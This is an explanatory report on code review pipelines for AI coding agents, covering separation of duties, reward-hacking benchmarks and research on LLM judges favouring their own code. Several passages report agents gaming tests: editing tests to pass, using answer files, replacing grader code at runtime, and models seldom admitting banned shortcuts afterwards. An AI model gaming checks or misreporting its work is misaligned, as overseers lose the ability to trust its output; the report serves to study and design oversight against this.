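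In the strict pipeline, someone other than the writer maintains the required tests, and the platform merges a change once the tests pass and the reviewer has approved that exact version. The last condition is easy to overlook, but if an approval stays valid after further edits, the writer can add lines that nobody approved while tidying its code.

Two other gaps don't show up in a table of rights. If both agents run under one developer's account, each has all of that account's rights, and only their prompts separate them. An agent that can edit the pipeline's settings can remove a test from the required list without changing the test itself.

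### What the standards require

NIST, the US standards institute, covers separation of duties in control AC-5 of SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. AC-5 requires an organisation to identify the duties that need separating and set access permissions to match. NIST says this includes dividing functions "among different individuals or roles". The stated aim is to prevent people from abusing their privileges, so AC-5 was not designed mainly to catch honest mistakes.

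A stricter control, CM-5(4), blocks changes to components the organisation selects unless "two qualified individuals approve and implement such changes". Both need the expertise to judge whether the change correctly implements what the organisation approved, and both are accountable for it. A related control, CM-9(1), assigns the design of the change process to staff who are not directly involved in development, which is a good reason to prevent the writer from changing the pipeline's settings.

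CM-5(4) seems to require people, since it is hard to see how a model could be accountable in the sense NIST intends. AC-5 does not specify whether software can fill a "role". NIST's control on least privilege extends to "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes a coding agent well. If an agent acts on a developer's behalf, the two are arguably one party, so a developer who approves the agent's patch would be approving their own change. NIST doesn't draw that conclusion, but GitHub's rule for Copilot has the same effect, because it bars the developer working with the agent from supplying the required approval.

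The *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI Security Standards Council, 2024) requires companies that handle card payments to review custom software before release. If the review is manual, the reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author" who know secure coding, and management must approve the change. The manager can be anyone formally accountable for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer, so a manual review involves at least three people.

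These conditions apply only to manual reviews. The standard also allows automated review, for which it requires neither a reviewer other than the author nor management approval. Read literally, the standard would let a model review payment code it had just written. The council may have had in mind scanning tools, which search for known weaknesses and don't write the code they scan, and an assessor might well reject the literal reading. The text leaves unclear whether a language model's review counts as automated, and whether a person then has to approve the release.

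Guidance written specifically for agents offers less to go on. Kamalı and colleagues propose a five-stage review process, from the creation of the pull request to a retrospective after it, with people in control at the key decision points, but this is a research proposal that no one is required to follow. GitHub's rules for Copilot are closer to a working policy, but they apply only in projects that require approvals.

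### Why the writer should not control the tests

When a test fails, an agent with full write access can fix the code or change the test. Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026) uses this choice to explain reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good evaluation without doing the task as intended. Exame adds that the term does not imply a human intention to cheat.

An agent can also damage a test in good faith. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, when Claude Opus 5's own checks failed on faulty code, it nearly always blamed the checks. An agent that does this and has write access to a project's tests might break a correct test while trying to fix it.

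Measured rates of such shortcuts vary widely among current models. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December with a benchmark for reward hacking. According to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan's announcement defines reward hacking as exploiting weaknesses in objectives or evaluation criteria, but does not list the scenarios. It is unclear how many of them involve code, let alone tests that the agent can edit, so the 0.8% figure is not an estimate of how likely Astra is to alter a test.

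Even a low rate of cheating can matter. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. A model that cheated on 0.8% of its opportunities, independently each time, would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance would be over 98%.

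CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, produced much higher figures. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* describes tasks in ten categories, including programming. In each task, the agent could access a file containing a ready-made answer, and the instructions did not expressly forbid using it. A version of OpenAI's Astra used the file in 48.2% of trials. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in only 5% of game tasks but in all tasks that called for complex reports or factual answers. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark.

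Copying an answer that nobody has forbidden is less serious than rewriting a test, and some developers would hardly call it cheating. The rates differ between the two benchmarks, and between categories within one of them, which suggests that they depend heavily on what the agent can access and what its instructions forbid. A team can control both access and instructions, but it cannot infer from either benchmark how often an agent will game the tests in its own project.

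Seeing the check may be enough to lead a model to game it. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) recounts a 2025 finding by the evaluator METR about older models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On certain research-engineering tasks where these models could see the scoring function, they gamed it in up to 100% of runs, sometimes by replacing parts of the grader's code while it ran.

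A newer experiment supports the same conclusion. Researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed graded tasks they could find. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model then gamed other graded tasks. It did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, except when the researchers told it that it would be graded and left a grader clearly visible. The case was deliberately extreme, but it gives a reason to keep the deciding tests out of the writer's sight, as the hidden-test pipelines do, as well as out of its control.

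NIST looked at the same problem in its own records of agent evaluations, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating. One type it found is "solution contamination", where an agent solves a task with information it was not supposed to have and would not have in real work. Read-only access to the tests prevents tampering but does not prevent solution contamination.

Asking the agent afterwards whether it kept to the rules is a poor substitute for restricting its access. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute took banned shortcuts. When asked later, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. The institute counted an action as cheating when a model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It treats its counts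 as lower bounds because the model that monitored the runs may have missed cases. Comparing the test files before and after the change is more dependable than asking the agent, and takes little work.

Locking the tests is a problem when a test is wrong. Buntz also reports that when OpenAI audited problems from SWE-bench Verified, it found flawed tests in 59.4% of those it examined. An agent that cannot change a wrong test has to either stop or break correct code. A workable compromise is to let the writer add tests freely but put any proposed changes to existing tests in a separate pull request. The existing tests stay in force until another party approves that request.

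### Human sign-off

A pipeline could satisfy the strict table with two agents and no people. The usual argument for adding a person starts with accountability. Somebody has to answer for a change that exposes customers' data, and a model cannot. A person may also know what the request was for. For example, only someone at the shop can say whether "orders over 100" should include an order of exactly 100. Kamalı and colleagues add that people on the team need to understand the code they are responsible for, which they are less likely to do if agents both write and approve it.

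Signing is enough to make a person formally accountable. The other two benefits depend on reading the change, which reviewers may not have time to do. Shen and colleagues cite telemetry from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams with high AI adoption. With that increase, a team that has 40 hours a week for review and used to average 30 minutes per pull request could review about 42 a week instead of 80, while agents produce more of them. Shen and colleagues also cite a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted the Cursor agent. Developers added 281% more lines of code in the first month, but the increase did not last beyond two months. In another case they cite, one developer used an agent to open as many pull requests in three days as in the previous three years without one.

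Review time could have risen because pull requests are larger, the code is harder to follow or reviewers find more to fix. We can't tell which from the figure alone, but the rise doesn't suggest that people have stopped reading. Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which AI-generated contributions needed more rounds of review than human-written ones, and evidence that developers can rely too heavily on AI output. The argument depends on how often people approve code they haven't read, and none of this evidence measures that.

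If 18.6% of test-passing patches are wrong, as with the agent patches that Shen and colleagues counted, 100 such patches include about 19 wrong ones. An approver who reads a random quarter of the 100, catches every error in that quarter and approves the rest unread will still pass about 14 wrong patches. Others may trust those 14 more because they carry a person's signature.

The PCI Security Standards Council calls code review tiring, says it works best on small amounts of code at a time, and advises companies to monitor reviewers' workload. AI assistance might reduce that workload, but Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers with AI help found more minor issues and no additional serious ones.

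An agent with its own account and the right to approve could keep up with any volume of changes. This would separate the authority to approve a change from its writer, but the agent might not be a good judge. Shen and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and effort level and concluded that none was a strong gate. A team can also divide approvals by risk, as the Claude Code team does by reserving human approval for riskier changes.

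### Amazon's disputed rule

Amazon is the best-known company to have faced this choice in public, and accounts of what it decided conflict. In December 2025 an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times linked the outage to an AI coding agent. In February 2026, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It announced new safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access".

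Amazon's explanation supports controlling permissions. The Stack quotes the company as saying the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Both accounts can be true, since an agent that inherits excessive permissions can do more damage, whoever set them. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers production access for an agent. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that Amazon's internal users of its coding tool Kiro had not always had colleagues review AI-written code.

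In March, after several outages of Amazon's retail site, The Decoder reported a stricter rule under which junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted change. Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki.

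Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites press reports of internal documents alongside this denial. A draft written for a meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. In another document, senior vice president Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset", also reported from internal documents, which required engineers to document changes and get two reviews before deploying to 335 critical systems.

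The peer-review rule is therefore the only one of these that Amazon has confirmed. The two reported rules would also have different effects. A rule for AI-assisted changes depends on engineers declaring that they used AI, and sends even trivial edits to the most senior and scarcest reviewers. In the wiki incident, by Amazon's account, a person acted on the bad advice, so a rule limited to AI-written code would not have applied. The other rule, two reviews for every change to a critical system, would apply whether a person or an AI wrote the change, and would leave the rest of the code to lighter checks.

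## Does a model favour code because it wrote it?

A pipeline can bar the session that wrote a change from approving it and have another session of the same model decide instead. That session may still judge unfairly if models have a self-preference, meaning they rate their own output above other output of equal quality. A new session removes the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured, because that bias depends on the conversation, but a preference for something in the code itself would remain.

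Suppose Claude and GPT each write the shop's discount function, and Claude, shown both without names, prefers its own. Claude may be right, because GPT's version wrongly gives the discount on orders of exactly 100. If both versions are correct, Claude may have preferred the one with a docstring (a comment inside a function that explains what it does), and it might make the same choice between two functions by other authors. Or Claude may have favoured its own version because it recognised it. People tend to call all three self-preference, but the claims differ in strength and need different experiments.

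| Claim | Comparison needed | What has to stay fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model rates its own code highly | its code against other models' code | the task, the prompt and the order of the options |
| It overrates its own code | its code against code that is equally good or equally wrong | all of that, plus the quality of the code and how hard it is to judge |
| It overrates the code because it recognises it | the same code with and without recognition | all of that, plus the style of the code and how predictable the model finds it |

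### Recognition or familiarity

The third claim goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). In that study, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model then compared one of its own summaries with one by another model or a person. Separate prompts asked which summary was better and which the model had written. Every pair appeared in both orders, because the models often changed their preference when the order was reversed (25% of the time for GPT-4 and 89% for Llama 2).

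The models tended to favour their own summaries, and GPT-4 could pick out its own with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could recognise their own summaries with over 90% accuracy. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them. The same relationship held for models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length or vowel count of two summaries, so it does not seem to be a side effect of training for recognition.

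Panickssery and colleagues caution that a correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. They also labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled with their own name on one of the two collections of articles, but the swap made no clear difference on the other. A name can sometimes change a choice between two texts, although it barely changed the ratings of single patches in the study by Khullar and colleagues.

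*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that training a model to recognise text as its own can make it prefer that text. After GPT-OSS 20B was trained to claim Qwen's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers to general requests 1.14 places higher on average. Training models to claim their own text usually raised their ranking of it too, though for one of the three models the ranking mostly fell.

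It is less clear whether this happens in ordinary models, because St. Amand and colleagues also found the reverse effect. Untrained models tend to claim as their own whichever text they consider better, so they recognise their work well when it is paired with a weaker model's and badly when it is paired with a stronger model's. If a model both claims and prefers a piece of code, that alone doesn't show which judgment came first. Most models still did slightly better than chance against equally capable ones, so they seem to have some ability to recognise their own work apart from its quality.

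Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a rival explanation in which recognition plays no part. They used conversations in which people had already chosen between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models. Part of it may not be bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, and the few in which they didn't may have been close calls, on which any judge would often disagree with them.

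To explain the bias, Wataoka and colleagues looked at perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens of a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A model's own text is usually more predictable to it than other text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and is 10 when the model gives every token a probability of one tenth. Most of the models used as judges favoured the more predictable answer, several of them more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, most were about as likely to choose another model's answer as their own.

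On this account, a model favours its own text only because that text is familiar. The main weakness is that the researchers could not obtain perplexities, their measure of familiarity, for GPT-4, which showed the most bias. Their evidence comes from small open models from 2023 and from Llama models, which showed a similar pattern.

If a model favours its own code because that code is familiar, hiding the author's name won't reduce the bias. The model will also be too lenient with conventional-looking code by any author, and too likely to flag an unusual branch that exists to support one old client. A reviewing model from another developer will help only as far as different code is familiar to it.

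### When the judge cannot solve the problem

Neither study could establish for certain which answer was better, since summaries and conversations have no correct answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions about facts, and short Python tasks with tests, which do have correct answers. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The cases where exactly one of the two answers is correct show whether a judge that prefers its own answer is justified or mistaken.

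When the strong models Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 70B preferred their own answer in these cases, they were right more than 95% of the time in mathematics and 81% to 89% of the time on the code and factual questions. But this is weak evidence of good judgment. If a model's answer is right in 90 of 100 such cases, it can always pick its own answer, without reading either answer, and be right 90% of the time.

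Cases where the judge's own answer was wrong are more informative, and they resemble reviewing a faulty patch. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer to a correct one 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. On code, the larger models did so roughly 50% to 75% of the time. Stronger models made fewer errors but were generally more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong, although this trend was weaker for code.

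*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler explanation for these figures than favouritism. A judge that got a problem wrong probably doesn't know how to solve it, so it may fail to recognise the correct answer no matter whose wrong answer it is compared with. A judge that guesses will choose its own wrong answer half the time, which would look like a strong bias.

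Their correction adds a control. For each problem the judge got wrong, they found another model that also got it wrong, and asked the judge to compare that model's answer with the same correct one. If a judge picks its own wrong answer with a probability of 40% and the other model's with a probability of 35%, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference. The table shows the effect on Python tasks for six of the eleven models.

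| Judge | Chose its own wrong code over correct code | Excess over another model's wrong code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.7% | 9.0 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.0% | 8.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.1% | −0.4 points |

Roytburg and colleagues averaged the judges' probabilities instead of counting verdicts, so the middle column can't be compared directly with Chen and colleagues' figures. The problem is clearest with Qwen2.5-3B, which chose its own wrong code half the time but did the same with other models' wrong code. Qwen2.5-72B looked like one of the fairer judges before the correction and had the largest bias after it.

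Across repeats of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all, only 51% of the initial findings remained statistically significant, and 10.4% of the measured bias exceeded the control. In these repeats, more of the bias survived on the open-ended tasks from *Beyond the Surface* (2025) than in mathematics or code. The result reversed on the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's. That reversal depends on GPT-5's judgement of which summaries were inferior.

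Still, seven of the eleven models kept a significant excess on the Python tasks, between 1 and about 10 points. Each figure rests on only 45 to 147 wrong answers, and the excess need not come from authorship. A model that misunderstands a task will find its own wrong answer convincing because the answer contains the same misunderstanding, but it may notice a different mistake in another model's answer. To test this explanation, the researchers used only wrong answers that matched the judge's own. The results were similar but less precise, which suggests that such misunderstandings don't explain all of the excess.

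The correction also weakens the case for having judges reason before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they did this. With the control in place, reasoning helped inconsistently, and some Qwen models became more biased. Reasoning may often help because it lets the judge solve the problem it had got wrong, which would be just as useful for catching another model's errors.

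Some models even favour other models' answers over their own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score answers to 100 general requests, and paired answers whose scores were almost equal. Each of 20 other models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one from another model. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers. It chose its own answer, whichever answer came first, in 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42% for pairs of other models' answers. Only about 3% of the requests involved code, and the paired answers were equally good only as judged by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the results varied enough between models that it is unsafe to assume any given model will favour its own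 answers.

### What happens with code

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, tested something closer to code review. Eight models judged Java and Python functions one at a time against a short description. The functions came from the same eight models and from people, and the benchmark's tests showed which were correct. The researchers measured bias as the share of functions a judge called correct minus the share that passed the tests.

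GPT-4-turbo, the most accurate judge, overrated its own Java functions by 41 percentage points and those of the other models by 19 to 35. Its bias toward its own code was statistically significant, but the effect size was negligible by the usual standard. No other judge showed a significant bias toward its own code.

The general tendency to overrate code is a bigger problem than self-preference. GPT-4-turbo passed 50% of the wrong Java functions, regardless of who wrote them. On Python it passed 35% of the wrong functions but only 46% of the correct ones. Removing self-preference from such a reviewer would still leave it a poor one. These models are old, and current ones judge code much better, so the comparison between the two biases is more useful than the error rates.

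Crupi and colleagues also report that every judge underrated code written by people, and they suggest that human code looks less natural to a model. That would fit the familiarity account. But they kept only human functions that passed the tests, so the only mistake a judge could make on these functions was to underrate them. A fairer comparison looks only at correct code, and there GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of all Java functions but only 53% of the human ones. Even this gap may partly reflect difficulty, because the human functions covered every problem, including those the models could not solve.

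A smaller comparison with newer models had mixed results. *CodeAlignBench* (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 judge whether code by Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed a developer's instructions. In one of four settings, Claude's lead over Gemini was 7 points larger when Claude was the judge than when GPT-5 was. In the other three, Claude rated itself slightly less favourably than GPT-5 rated it.

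### Recognising code by its comments

*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) is the most careful test of whether models recognise their own code. Five models (DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 Fast, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) solved short Python problems from three benchmarks. Each model then read solutions one at a time and answered whether it had written each one. A third of the solutions were its own, so a model that always answered "no" would be right two thirds of the time. The paper therefore uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the model's own solutions that it says it wrote, and the other solutions that it says it didn't. Always answering "no" scores 50% on this measure.

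Balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58% for every model on every benchmark. The models differed mainly in how often they classified code as their own. GPT-5 classified none of the 1,668 solutions it was given as its own, while Grok and Gemini classified most solutions as their own, including many written by other models.

When the models saw two solutions and had to pick their own, their accuracy varied widely. GPT-5 was right 82% of the time against Grok. Claude Haiku was right 84% of the time against DeepSeek but only 32% against GPT-5, well below chance, and DeepSeek was below chance against every opponent. Length explains most of this pattern. Across 14 combinations of models, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was the longer one. The models mostly picked the longer and better documented solution, so whether a model appeared to recognise its own code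 depended largely on whether it had written more than its opponent.

Models also associate coding styles with particular models, sometimes wrongly. When GPT-5.3-Codex was asked which of two solutions was by Claude Opus 4.6 and which was by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it was right 7.8% of the time. It usually attributed the solution with a docstring to Claude. Claude Haiku does write docstrings almost every time, but Opus almost never did on these tasks.

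Barkhordar and Thapa then used a program to normalise the code. It removed comments, docstrings and type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds), gave local variables neutral names and made the layout uniform. The code still passed the same tests. GPT-5's accuracy against Grok fell from 82% to 45%, and ten of the twelve results they re-tested were no longer distinguishable from chance. The other two tracked differences in length that the program had not removed.

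The normalised code still contained information about which model wrote it. A simple classifier trained on examples could tell GPT-5's normalised solutions from other models' 93% to 96% of the time. The language models didn't use this information when asked who wrote the code. It could in principle still influence their verdicts, so the researchers also tested preference directly.

In that test, a model chose the better of two anonymous solutions, one of which it had written. It was told to put correctness first and ignore comments and formatting. The model that wrote the other solution and a neutral third model judged the same pairs. If all three prefer the same solution, it is probably better, so a model shows self-preference only when it favours its own solution more than the other judges do. The only clear case was between Claude Haiku and DeepSeek.

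| Version of the code | Claude chose Claude's | Gemini chose Claude's | DeepSeek chose Claude's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 75.2% | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Normalised | 47.8% | 48.9% | 43.5% |

On the original code, Claude supported its own solutions 11.8 points more than Gemini did. The gap was about the same when both solutions passed the tests or both failed, so Claude was not just better at spotting correct code. After normalisation, Claude supported its own solutions 1.1 points less than Gemini did. The remaining gap of 4.3 points between Claude and DeepSeek is not significant.

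Claude also preferred documented code when neither solution was its own, choosing it 76% of the time when judging between Gemini and DeepSeek. It showed no preference for its own code over Gemini's, which is also documented. These results support the explanation based on style over the one based on recognition. They don't show that predictability is the relevant feature of style, because Barkhordar and Thapa did not measure perplexity and their program changed many features at once.

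The solutions averaged only 7 to 20 lines, and GPT-5 was the only flagship model to judge its own work. The ten results at chance have margins of error that extend up to 14 points from 50%, so they don't rule out a moderate ability to recognise code.

### Accepting corrections

A writer also has to judge its own work when a reviewer sends back findings, as in GitHub's and paddo's arrangements. If the writer rejected correct findings to defend its code, even a good review might not improve the code.

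In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this with short texts instead of code. The tasks had requirements that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. They collected drafts that broke a requirement and paired each with one small edit that the program confirmed as a fix. The model that wrote the draft decided in its original conversation whether to accept the edit. A model from another family also decided whether to accept it, but in a new conversation. Neither model was told that the program had approved the edit.

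Over 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and other models rejected 20.4%. The difference is −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so there is no sign that models resisted corrections more when the draft was their own. In 38 of 39 rejections, the writer gave a specific objection, for example that the edit spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. A model said that it preferred the original only once.

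The comparison cannot separate the effect of authorship from differences in strictness between models, because a different model made the second decision. Models from all four families rejected 14% to 18% of the edits when judging their own drafts, while outside models rejected 9% to 44%, depending on whose drafts they were judging. Guey and Bougault say they cannot rule out effects smaller than about 13 points. They also used mid-tier models, because stronger ones break too few of these simple requirements.

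This result is compatible with the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found, since a model may overrate its own patch and still accept a specific fix. If the same holds for code, reviewers have another reason to send the writer concrete findings, preferably with a failing test. The result provides little evidence about disputes over what a program should do.

### What hiding the author or the style can fix

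Hiding the author takes little effort and removes any effect of the name. A team that wants a blind review also has to remove the name from commit messages and hide the account that opened the pull request. The benefit is probably small when reviewing a single patch, because stated authorship changes such ratings very little. It may be larger when a judge chooses between patches by several models, because swapped labels changed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in such comparisons.

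Normalising the code goes further, because it removes features that a judge may favour for reasons unrelated to correctness. Telling the judge to ignore these features is not enough, as Claude Haiku's preference for documentation shows. Comments can also contain false claims. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tests judges by adding comments that call the code correct or describe it wrongly, and by renaming variables. None of these edits changes what the program does.

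But comments and names also carry information that a reviewer needs. For example, the branch for the old client looks like a mistake without a comment to explain it. A reviewer should also assess whether the names are clear and the documentation is good. A team can avoid this problem by using normalised code only to check whether the patch is correct, with the requirements stated separately, and using the original code for everything else.

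Normalising code can also change the verdict. Crupi and colleagues took functions that GPT-4-turbo had rightly accepted and rewrote them without changing what they did, for instance by turning one kind of loop into another or renaming a variable. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. A verdict that changes after normalisation depends on something other than the code's behaviour, but the cause may be an unreliable judge rather than a bias toward its own style.

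Neither measure helps when the writer and reviewer have learned the same error. If both models have wrongly learned that bond markets interpolate interest rates linearly, the reviewer will approve a linear formula regardless of who is named as the author or how the code is styled.

### Long agent sessions

None of these experiments covers a patch that an agent has built over several hours in a large project. St. Amand and colleagues say their results may not carry over to much longer texts, and the solutions in *Style, Not Self* were shorter than most real patches. A longer patch gives a model more of its own writing to recognise, but an agent that follows the project's existing conventions may leave fewer traces of its own style.

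An experiment could settle much of this by giving agents from several developers the same real tasks, then using hidden tests and people to establish which patches are wrong. Each model would review each patch separately in a new session, without being told which model wrote it. The main measure would be how much more often a model approves its own wrong patches than other models' wrong patches on the same tasks, since this controls for tasks the model cannot solve. A neutral judge would also review the patches to show whether the model's own wrong patches are simply harder to catch.

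Repeating the reviews on normalised code would separate the effect of style from other causes. For open models, the researchers could also record how predictable each patch is to the reviewer, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) does when testing whether judges favour their own model family. If the preference disappears among equally predictable patches, familiarity is the likely cause. If it remains among patches that match in both style and predictability, self-recognition becomes more plausible.

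The effect of the session needs to be tested separately. The model that wrote the patch could review it in the full original conversation, in a version where a summary replaces the early part, and in a new session. Researchers could also insert another model's patch into the conversation as if the reviewer had written it. That would show whether leniency in a long session comes from having written the code or only from seeing it presented as the reviewer's own.

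Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose a reviewer passes 40% of other models' wrong patches and 45% of its own. An unpaired comparison would need roughly 1,500 wrong patches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Matching patches on the same tasks would reduce that number, but probably not to the 45 to 147 wrong answers per model on which the current figures for code are based.

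## Do different models miss the same errors, and does a stronger reviewer matter more?

A model that doesn't favour its own code can still pass a wrong patch if it shares the writer's gaps in knowledge. A different model may help because it makes different mistakes, or because it is better at finding errors. Most comparisons of same-model and cross-model review change both factors at once.

### Independent programs that fail together

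Engineers relied on different programmers making different mistakes long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. Airbus used a two-program variant in the flap controls of the A310. The theory behind the method assumes the versions fail independently.

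*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. A program counted as finished once it passed 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

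Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If program *i* fails on a share *p*ᵢ of inputs and failures are independent, the chance that none fails on a given input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

The chance that exactly one fails, *P*₁, is the sum of *P*₀*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ) over all the programs, and the chance that two or more fail is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. With the measured failure rates, two or more programs should have failed on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

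About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results at limited precision. Other programs overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line.

The test assumes that every input is equally likely to make a given program fail, so it shows that failures cluster but not why. Some inputs may have been hard for anyone, or the students may have shared misconceptions, and Knight and Leveson did not rule out either explanation. They also noted that several versions might still be better than one, though by less than the theory predicted. Some advocates of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described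 it inaccurately.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five agent products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. They gave the original specification to 23 models, each of which wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

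One geometry error was by far the most common. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them when they form an obtuse triangle. Changing the product did little to prevent the shared error. Among programs that failed at all, 34 of 52 pairs from the same product (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of 158 pairs from different products (55%).

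Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per program to 131 per trio across all possible trios. More than half of that 387 comes from a single program that failed 10,469 times, which any two better programs will outvote. But when two programs in a trio draw the wrong circle, voting returns their wrong answer.

The experiments show how often separate authors share a misconception when writing code. The same models would probably miss the resulting mistake less often as reviewers, because a model that would draw the wrong circle might still notice the mistake in someone else's program.

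### Whether models choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions make shared mistakes easy to count, because two models can give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 350 models. On Helm, a leaderboard with answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

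Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. On Helm, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and about 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, even if different companies made them. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added about 7 points, a shared base architecture 8, and the same increase in accuracy 5. So a team that pairs the best models from two companies may get less variety than it expects.

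Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This overrated models less accurate than the marking model, because wrong answers they had in common with it counted as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the marking model had made a mistake. A model that reviews code by comparing it with its own solution could make both errors, passing a bug it would have written itself and rejecting correct code where its own solution is wrong.

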